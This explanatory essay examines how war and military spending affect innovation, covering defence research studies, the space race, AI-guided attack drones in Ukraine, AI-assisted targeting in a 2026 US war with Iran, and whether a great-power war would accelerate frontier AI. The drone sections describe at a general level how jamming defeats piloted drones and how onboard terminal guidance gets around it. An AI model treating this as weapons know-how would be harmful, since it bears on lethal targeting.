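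They applied this method to 26 industries in 26 mostly rich countries from 1987 to 2009. On average, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies in that industry to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent the following year.

In 2002 the US government paid for $4,306 million of research by American aerospace companies, of which $3,027 million, or about 70 per cent, was for defence. The companies spent another $5,349 million of their own. The preferred estimate is that private research changes by 0.518 per cent for each 1 per cent change in public funding. Removing the defence money would therefore cut private research by about 36 per cent, or $1,948 million, which means that each defence dollar brought in about 64 cents of private research.

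This example extrapolates far beyond the data, in which no government suddenly cut an industry's research funding by 70 per cent. The direction of the effect is also more certain than its size, because estimates of the return per dollar vary widely. At average values across all the countries, an extra public dollar is associated with about six dollars of private research, while a separate analysis of individual French companies gives only 85 cents per euro.

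Companies might also do more research because a larger defence budget means they can expect to sell more weapons. But Moretti and colleagues found that neither military wages nor purchases that involved no research were associated with more private research, so expected sales are probably not the main explanation.

Alternatively, the money may only have raised researchers' salaries. In simple comparisons across countries, the number of researchers rose considerably more than their pay, but the estimates that use the defence instrument are too imprecise to confirm this. The extra researchers may also have come from other industries, in which case part of the gain was redirection.

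When one country increased government-funded research in an industry, companies in the same industry in other countries tended to increase their own research. American defence funding for chemical research, for example, would probably raise private chemical research in Germany. A government that funds military research to get ahead may therefore also encourage research in other countries, including its rivals.

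American defence research rose by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They caution that they did not compare defence research with other public research, so their results do not show that it is the best way to encourage innovation.

### Military spending over 125 years

Studies of towns and industries can miss effects that reach the whole economy. Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, looked for these effects in American national data from 1890 to 2015. They used an existing record of military news, which estimates how much people at the time expected military spending to change. Expectations matter because companies start to react before the government spends the money. Most of the wars were abroad, so the state of the American economy is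 unlikely to have caused them.

Their statistical model relates each quarter's output, productivity and government spending to the previous 15 years. Most such models go back only a year or so, but a new technology can take a decade or more to spread. When the economists ran the model on artificial data with no long-run effect, it did not tend to produce a false one.

Productivity, patents, private investment and consumption all fell after news of higher military spending. They recovered after several years and then rose above the level the model predicted without that news. Military spending therefore crowded out private innovation in the short run but increased it later.

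The fiscal multiplier summarises the effect on output:

*multiplier = total extra output ÷ total extra government spending*

If the government spends an extra $100 billion over some period and output is $150 billion higher in total, the multiplier is 1.5. A multiplier below one means output rose by less than the extra spending, so some private activity must have fallen. The table gives the average estimates from the main version of the model. In the last column, a larger number means a less certain estimate.

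| Years after the news | Multiplier | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 1.77 | 0.66 |

Other versions of the model put the 15-year multiplier between 1.7 and 2. The uncertainty at 15 years is large, partly because 125 years contain only about eight separate periods of that length. A true value not much above one would be consistent with the data.

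The long-run result also depends on three very large mobilisations, all by the same country. Antolin-Diaz and Surico report in a footnote that the result survives if they leave out any one or two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War. If they leave out all three, the long-run effects on output and productivity become small and statistically insignificant. They reasonably conclude that any one of these wars is enough to produce the effect and that none is essential. But this also means that smaller conflicts and build-ups, such as the Vietnam War and the rearmament of the 1980s, do not show the effect on their own.

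### Public research without a war

Antolin-Diaz and Surico think research explains the long-run gain. Military news raised all kinds of government spending at first, but research fell as a share of the total because so much went on equipment and buildings. Ten years later, only research spending was still clearly higher. Research averaged about 3 per cent of government spending over the whole period.

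To test this explanation, they replaced the military news in the model with unexpected changes in government research spending. The largest increases came with the Manhattan Project, the space programme of the 1960s and the Strategic Defense Initiative. These changes correlated only weakly with the military news (0.17). The Korean War, for example, greatly increased military spending but did not bring a comparable surge in research.

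Public research had larger and longer-lasting effects on output and productivity than military spending, and there was no clear early fall in patents. The economists found similar results using only data from after the Second World War. This supports Higgs's objection to Ruttan, that government funding matters more than whether it is military, so a country does not need to fight to get the economic benefits of research.

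But Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the big research programmes partly to rivalry with Germany and then with the Soviet Union, so a government without a rival might not have paid for research on this scale. Their results therefore separate the effects of research from those of fighting much better than from those of hostility between countries.

### The space race

The race to the Moon is a good test of research driven by rivalry without fighting. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at 4.4 per cent in 1966. Its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) examines how this expansion affected American manufacturing.

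NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at the work, so those companies might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore needed a measure of space technology that did not depend on NASA's choices. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that spaceflight required, then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already worked on them. They compared the growth of these industries with that of others from 1947 to 1992.

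Kantor explains in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others. But they did not become much more productive, and other industries in the same counties did not benefit. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, so the time new technology takes to spread does not fully explain the weak results.

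Inventors moved towards the places that received NASA money, which could have made the local gains larger than the national ones. Kantor and Whalley tested this with a model of migration and trade and found that the local and national effects were about the same. The size of the multiplier is less certain. In their 2023 draft of *Moonshot*, they estimated it at about 1.6, more than five times the published figure, though in neither version did they find productivity gains spreading to neighbouring companies.

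Their study may miss some of the benefits. It covers manufacturing but not NASA's own laboratories or the universities NASA funded. It also compares counties, so it can't easily detect gains that reach every county at once. NASA's early orders for computer chips, for instance, helped lower the price for buyers everywhere. This may partly explain why Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who used national data, found large gains from public research in general. The space race may also have simply been a poor investment by economic standards, while other programmes did better.

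Kantor's explanation is that the space race combined existing ideas and sped up their development without producing much new knowledge. If that is right, a government can bring one technology forward by years while adding little to overall innovation.

### How these results fit with Field's

Field and the more optimistic studies disagree less than they seem to, mainly because they cover different periods. Field compares 1941 with 1948. Antolin-Diaz and Surico also find that productivity and patents fall in the first years after a military build-up, and that the multiplier rises clearly above one only after about eight years. If the Second World War followed that pattern, most of the gains would have come in the 1950s, after Field's comparison ends.

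The effect also depends on the scale of military research. Defence research averaged 0.58 per cent of American national output in the period Moretti and colleagues studied, and engineers were usually available for both military and civilian projects. In the 1940s the government was taking over whole industries and closing civilian research programmes, so companies had little chance to add research of their own. Military research could therefore crowd in private research at ordinary levels of defence spending and still severely crowd it out in a total war.

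The OSRD results are also consistent with a general decline in patenting, because it could have boomed in a few electronics clusters while falling across most of American industry.

Field disagrees with Antolin-Diaz and Surico mainly about what would have happened without the war. Field compares the 1940s with the very fast progress of the 1930s and assumes that pace would have continued. Antolin-Diaz and Surico compare each build-up with what they would expect from 125 years of data, which is a less demanding standard. If Field's assumption is right, part of the later gain was only a return to the economy's earlier path. Some of the later rise in patents may also have come from companies returning to inventions they had postponed. That cannot so easily explain why productivity stayed above its expected level, though, so the war probably had some real long-run benefits. How large they were,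 and whether they made up for the losses of the 1940s, is still uncertain.

### Countries where the fighting takes place

Nearly all the favourable evidence comes from the United States, which fought its largest twentieth-century wars overseas. Its laboratories and factories survived intact, and it gained scientists who had fled Europe. Antolin-Diaz and Surico's method relies on this distance, because a war at home would affect output directly as well as through government spending. Their multiplier cannot be applied to a country being bombed or invaded. Moretti and colleagues cover many more countries, but in a period when almost none of them had fighting on their own territory.

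The Civil War is the main exception in the American record, with patenting falling sharply in the South. Germany offers better evidence of how losing facilities and people affects science. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, compared German and Austrian university departments that had lost buildings to Allied bombing with those that had lost scientists to Nazi dismissals. Bombing reduced a department's research only temporarily. The loss of scientists did more harm, and departments had still not recovered decades later. These results suggest that a country's science recovers much sooner from the destruction of laboratories than from the death or permanent departure of researchers.

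War seems to redirect research toward weapons even in countries under attack, as Germany's growing investment in jets and rockets late in the Second World War suggests. Such a country is likely to lose innovation overall, but its government has even more reason to concentrate the remaining scientists on weapons.

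## Drones and battlefield AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine's engineers have worked under attack since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and many have turned to drones. Much of their progress comes from fast feedback. When the enemy finds a way to stop a drone, soldiers report the failures to the manufacturer, and a changed version can reach the front within weeks. OSRD's scientists did something similar with radar, but a drone company can often change its product with a software update.

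One small drone can kill only a few people. Drones become dangerous on a larger scale when huge numbers of them can operate autonomously. As long as every drone needs a pilot, the supply of trained pilots limits how many can attack at once, and software that replaced the pilot would remove that limit.

### From piloted drones to onboard guidance

The most common strike weapon of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. The Christian Science Monitor reports that these small, cheap aircraft began as racing toys for hobbyists. The military version carries explosives and crashes into its target.

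A drone's weak point is its radio link, because a jammer can broadcast noise on the same frequencies and cut off the pilot's video and controls. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that Russian forces put portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Pilots therefore lost control in the last seconds of the flight. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, and to as little as 10 per cent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming.

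Both armies responded by connecting some drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, but these drones can fly only as far as their cables reach. Ukrainian companies also developed software that could finish an attack without a link to the pilot.

CSIS describes how the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, works. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by radio. If jamming begins on the way, cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. When the pilot sees a target and locks on to it, the onboard computer tracks it on camera and steers the drone into it. The pilot can make small corrections if the radio still works, but the drone does not need them.

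The software needs to recognise a target before the drone comes within range of a jammer. Early versions could do this from about 300 metres, barely outside that range. By early 2025 the average in combat was about a kilometre, so the drone could lock on well before the jamming started.

American military policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The VGI-9 does not meet that definition because the pilot still chooses the target.

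### From experiments to mass use

Ukrainian developers turned to AI in 2023 to counter jamming, according to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026). In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a CSIS researcher's estimate of the military's goal for 2025, which was to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought, or about a million.

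*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range drones to 2026. One longer-range model is the Hornet, a small winged drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, September 2026). Total drone purchases have also grown. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion in 2026 to buy 9 million drones of all kinds.

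The feedback cycle of weeks therefore applies to improving a product that already works. Onboard guidance, which was new to these cheap drones, took about two years to go from first efforts to mass use, even in a country fighting for survival.

### How much the guidance helps

CSIS reports that onboard guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. The average number of drones needed for each hit is:

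*drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate*

Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the number of drones a unit uses for each hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. Guidance modules are cheap enough for that improvement to save money. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its module cost $50 to $100, while Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives $300. Even at $300, the cost per hit for a $500 drone would fall from about $3,300 to about $1,100.

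These hit rates come largely from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have products to sell. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts the unaided success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent, so guidance might help them reach their targets only about twice as often. A drone that reaches a tank may still fail to destroy it, because the software often cannot aim at a particular weak point.

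Pilots differ on how well AI targeting works. One told Reuters that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank would have been impossible without AI guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Another, whose unit had tested such systems, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. The successful attacks on Russian supply trucks in 2026 suggest that at least some systems have since improved.

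Steckler finds that every drone system in the war still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. The head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that claims about swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, were overstated.

### Feedback on both sides

Russia is learning from the same battles. It began developing autonomous guidance in 2023, the same year Ukraine's developers did, and on 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with drones that used this guidance. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia has also been sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, and analysts think it is using these attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later strikes.

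Russian guided bombs also became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

Ukraine's defences have improved as well. In late September, Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). In early December, the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 per cent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If officials counted the same way both times, the share getting through fell from 45 per cent to 20 per cent. Russia would then have to launch more than twice as many drones to do the same damage. It may try to do so, as President Zelensky said that internal Russian documents showed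 plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

Hit rates are a poor measure of technical progress because each side adapts to the other. A drone can improve every month and still hit its target less often if jamming improves faster.

### What the war supplied

Combat footage may be the war's hardest contribution to replace. A program learns to recognise tanks from many pictures in which people have marked them. Before 2022, no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. A volunteer team that later joined the Ukrainian defence ministry began by labelling roadside camera video. That footage lost much of its value when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, because the front was now visible mainly from the air. The team then built a large collection of labelled drone footage, with a separate test set that included tanks under camouflage and netting.

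Approved companies can train their software on parts of this collection inside a secure system. Ukraine has also created Brave1 Dataroom to share battlefield data with allied countries, as Hunder (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. In May 2026, after meeting the head of the American software company Palantir, then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that partners could train models on real data from a modern war while Ukraine got new technology faster, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

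Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, shows how quickly this data can improve a product. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, Zvook's team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the software, and then updates every station remotely.

Ukraine has also shortened its approval process for unmanned systems. Testing and approval took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that they did not worry about a new drone failing: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." They can do this because the drones are cheap and other models are available. Units can also order some equipment through a state-backed online market, using points they earn for confirmed hits, so manufacturers soon learn which designs soldiers want.

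Foreign governments provide some of the money. Denmark, for example, began paying Ukrainian manufacturers directly for weapons in 2024. Foreign companies also test their products in Ukraine. The American company Skydio sent drones that used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian jammers easily blocked. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a model that could resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The Hornet also comes from an American company, founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

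Relying on outside help can also slow Ukraine down. In November 2026, speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska cites a report that every mission using the service failed after three days of restrictions.

### Civilian parts and older military ideas

Very little of the underlying technology came from the war. Skydio first wrote its tracking software in 2014 so that consumer drones could follow athletes. Both armies use Nvidia's small Jetson computers, and Ukrainian companies build on free autopilot software and published computer-vision models. Zvook's sound recognition is a clear example of redirection, since it came from Respeecher, a Ukrainian company that had made artificial voices for Hollywood.

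Kasapoğlu (2026) warns in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign* that Ukraine's methods still rely heavily on Chinese components and materials, and that China dominates the supply of motors, sensors and battery cells.

The military ideas are old too. Steckler points out that American weapons had automatic target recognition and guidance for the final approach decades ago. The main changes are price and scale. A Ukrainian unit can now put such guidance on a drone that costs hundreds of dollars.

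The war in Ukraine therefore accelerated deployment much more than discovery. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, but no army had bought AI-guided FPV drones in large numbers before 2022, although the parts were already on sale. The United States, which has far more money, still had few cheap attack drones of any kind in 2025. This suggests that Ukraine is several years ahead of where a peacetime army would have been. The comparison is imperfect because American programmes were partly a response to the war.

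### AI targeting in the war with Iran

In its 2026 war with Iran, by contrast, the United States used AI mostly to help staff find targets and plan strikes. The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, in development since 2017. It relies primarily on computer vision, which picks out objects in images, and has recently begun using large language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. Strikes averaged about 340 a day, so finding targets was probably no longer the main limit on the bombing. The supply of aircraft and munitions, or the time commanders needed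 to approve strikes, may have mattered more.

Steckler documents AI being used for decision support, with human commanders responsible for the use of force. Shahid (2026) goes well beyond this evidence in *The Future of AI-Enabled Drone Warfare After the US–Iran Conflict*, writing that autonomous targeting systems drove the 13,000 strikes, faster than any human could verify. Still, the commanders' responsibility does not prove that they checked each target carefully. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the US military opened a formal investigation. Steckler does not attribute that strike to AI.

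Faster targeting did not bring strategic success either. Steckler compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was also a poor measure of progress.

### Eight barriers in the US military

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. The study uses drones to explain why the American military adopts AI slowly, and groups the reasons into eight barriers. The table's last column summarises how a total war against an equal opponent would probably affect each barrier, based on Steckler's discussion.

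| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models for small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | More research, but no instant solution |
| Cultural inertia | The army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though units had begun leaving the drones behind | Much weaker |
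| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Much weaker |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an older surveillance drone | Much weaker |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that building drones in the United States, without Chinese parts, costs 100 times as much | Slow improvement |
| Testing | The navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone first flew in 2013 but did not get clearance for operations until 2019 | Shorter tests, with more risk |
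| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI software update in 2024 because of doubts about using it in combat | Still difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Faster decisions, but still by people |

Political resistance also comes from outside government, including from technology workers and in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

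The study relies on interviews and examples, including Steckler's own service in a squadron that flew the Apache and Shadow together. It explains well why adoption is slow but cannot measure how many years each barrier delays it. Ukraine's experience supports the claim that danger weakens cultural resistance. Senior Ukrainian officers at first dismissed FPV and fibre-optic drones as low-tech, but changed their minds when the alternative was losing more territory.

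A war might end, or be lost, before an army overcomes the barriers that take longer to remove. Even Ukraine waited 15 months for its first F-16 fighters after the United States agreed to send them, and its pilots needed several more months to fly them effectively. Steckler therefore warns that if an army waits until a major war begins, it may be too late.

There are also exceptions in which a weapon reaches combat quickly. SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS. Less than a year later, LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran. The company had reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed, a design Russia had used in huge numbers against Ukraine. Copying a proven weapon avoided many of the usual delays.

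Some of the barriers protect soldiers and civilians. The rapid introduction of the M-16 in Vietnam left American marines with a rifle that often failed. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its weapons-testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 per cent. A failed FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, but a larger autonomous system could do far more harm if it mistook friendly troops for the enemy.

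### A new command and talks on new rules

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands direct forces from several services. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

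An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a goal of initial operation for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, though the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

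The command could reduce some of the bureaucratic and integration problems by putting scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It cannot by itself supply batteries, motors or better onboard computers. Central control has also failed to prevent delays before. The F-35 fighter programme ran more than a decade late, even though a single office has managed it for three services since 2001.

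International rules are moving more slowly. On 21 November 2026 UN talks ended with a pledge to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) likewise reports that most countries favoured a binding agreement, while those with the technology were reluctant.

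Ukraine took about two years to bring onboard guidance from the first efforts to mass use, so the weapons may change considerably before the rules exist. The effect of those rules will depend largely on how negotiators define autonomy. A rule requiring a person to choose each target would still allow drones like those with the VGI-9 but would forbid the Russian designs that find and select targets on their own.

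## Whether a great-power war would speed up frontier AI and biotechnology

Neither the war in Ukraine nor the war with Iran has set the most powerful countries directly against each other. A war between the United States and China would involve the two leading countries in frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given date), both of which are also among the leaders in biotechnology. Some researchers worry that such a war, or even the fear of one, would speed up the development of technologies far more dangerous than drones.

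### Great-power war as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord calls great-power war a risk factor. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or permanent collapse. A risk factor makes such dangers more likely, much as smoking raises the chance of several diseases. Its contribution is a subtraction:

*contribution of war = total risk today − total risk if the great powers could not go to war*

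Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* quotes his book's estimate that great-power war accounts for more than one percentage point of it. Both figures are personal judgements, since nobody has data on human extinction.

Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, written to advise donors, estimates about a one-in-three chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War or larger over the next century. Stephen Clare, who wrote it, later gave similar odds for roughly the next 30 years in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, so these estimates are uncertain. The Founders Pledge report describes five routes from great-power tension to catastrophe, including nuclear war and permanent totalitarian rule. Most of the risk in its model comes from failures of international cooperation and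 from new technologies such as advanced AI.

Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* argues that competition between states has "accelerated and even caused" the development of such technologies. The history of rockets and computers supports "accelerated" better than "caused". Founders Pledge also concedes that some effects on catastrophic risk are very uncertain in size and that some might reduce that risk.

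Much of this argument is about rivalry, which could affect AI quite differently from fighting. Rivalry can increase funding without damaging factories or disrupting trade.

### Emergency money in a rich field

Hardly anyone was paying to develop an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project, but private companies already spend far more on frontier AI than any wartime research agency spent. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The table compares this with peak spending on two American crash programmes, scaled to the US economy of 2025, and with a recent military budget request.

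| Spending | Amount a year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 budget | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion | About 3% |

The comparison is rough because some of the private money is spent outside the United States, and the Pentagon's figure includes drones and other vehicles but omits some AI software. Even so, five times the military request would be less than a tenth of what companies are spending. If a government spent the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did, it would add only about an eighth to existing spending.

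In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called, as its top recommendation, for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computing power, or compute, such a programme could add.

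Berg and Ho assumed spending at the Apollo programme's peak rate for three years, with chips becoming 30 per cent better value each year. A national project that used all those chips for a single 100-day training run could perform about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. An estimate based on Nvidia's sales of AI chips gave about 3 × 10^29. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They thought a national project could reach this by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the normal trend.

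Most of the money in this calculation was not extra. Berg and Ho found that spending at Apollo's rate was about what American companies were going to spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway. The gain comes mainly from putting the chips under one organisation, which would give the largest project four or five times as much compute. If the compute used for the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year, the time saved is:

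*years gained = log(increase in compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)*

A four- or fivefold increase would save 1 to 1.2 years, which matches their estimate that pooling alone would save about a year. Saving a second year depends on devoting a much larger share of the pooled chips to a single run.

A government could still gain compute by pooling companies' chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But Epoch expects the top companies' share to grow, perhaps greatly, within a few years. If one company eventually controlled half the chips a government could seize, pooling would only double that company's compute and save about six months.

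Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Developers run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and some of these must be done in sequence, so more chips would not speed them up much. The two-year estimate therefore seems closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, at least for a programme that relies on chips alone.

### Pooled knowledge and military customers

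A wartime government could also make companies share their methods, but leading AI companies probably have less to learn from one another than American radar engineers did from Britain. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, which suggests their systems had reached similar abilities at about the same time. Sharing would spare them some duplicated work, but each company might soon develop the same methods without it.

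Military orders would matter less for AI than they did for early computer chips, because AI companies already have a large commercial market and are struggling to meet demand. Epoch's researchers find that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

A military buyer could still speed up products that civilians do not want, such as targeting systems or tools for breaking into enemy networks. That would redirect AI research towards weapons even if general models advanced no faster. Military demand could also slow the training of new models, because chips used to analyse satellite images or plan supply routes are unavailable for training.

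### Deadlines and the length of a war

New AI infrastructure takes years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. A data centre of more than a gigawatt can take longer. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has a lead time of four to five years, though a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began.

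Electricity may be easier to obtain than chips. Berg and Ho calculate that the largest training run they considered would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants that large have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

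Like Germany in 1940, a government that expected a short war might put off such projects and concentrate on improving the tools it already had. A long war, or a long period of preparing for one, would leave more time for new factories to become useful.

### Chips, data centres and foreign staff

Dependence on Taiwan is the most serious weakness in any forecast that war would speed up AI development. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, but not enough to replace its Taiwanese factories. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a war between China and the United States could easily begin there. Berg and Ho acknowledge that such a war might stop Nvidia from supplying the hardware on which their estimate depends, although it might also make the government more determined to push ahead.

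Suppose a war stops the growth of compute for two years, and the American government pools all the chips it can reach. Pooling would bring a one-time gain of about one year of normal growth, so after two years the largest training run would be about a year behind where it would have been in peacetime, even if no data centre had been damaged. The national project would have more compute than the largest peacetime run only if the war left Taiwan's exports mostly intact or started after other countries had built enough chip factories.

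AI rivalry could help cause such a war. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that an American attempt to stifle China's AI progress might prompt China to try to seize Taiwan's chip factories, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Data centres are also large targets that are hard to hide. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American sites would be much harder to reach, but hackers could still attack the power grids and networks they depend on. If the factories that make replacement machines were lost too, AI companies might take longer to recover than Germany's bombed university departments did.

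War could also deter private investors, many of whom are funding data centres in the hope of worldwide sales. The US government could afford to replace much of that money, since it spent far more than 3 per cent of national output on the Second World War, but it could not buy chips if production had stopped.

People would be even harder to replace. Many leading researchers at American AI companies were born in China, and in a war the government might exclude them or they might leave. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer in California who lost his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism. He returned to China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile programme.

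### The Pentagon's strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

Three episodes in 2026 suggest how the American government might treat AI companies in a larger conflict. In January Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy directing the armed forces to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend. It also called for Pentagon contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the models purchased.

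The strategy was mainly a plan to deploy models faster. It relied on private companies to develop them, as one would expect given the difference in spending. If it works, soldiers will get new models sooner, but companies will not necessarily develop them sooner.

The Pentagon's demand to be allowed any lawful use of AI models led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. It threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems.

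On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. The American campaign against Iran began the next day, with Claude still part of the military's targeting system. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

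The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. This gave officials little power over Anthropic, so they turned to legal threats. In a great-power war they would have stronger legal and political grounds for such threats, and companies would probably find it harder to refuse. Their compliance could remove some limits on dangerous uses without making the models more capable. Coercion could also slow the military down, since enforcing the ban would have deprived it of a system it was using in combat.

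### The pause in cryptography research

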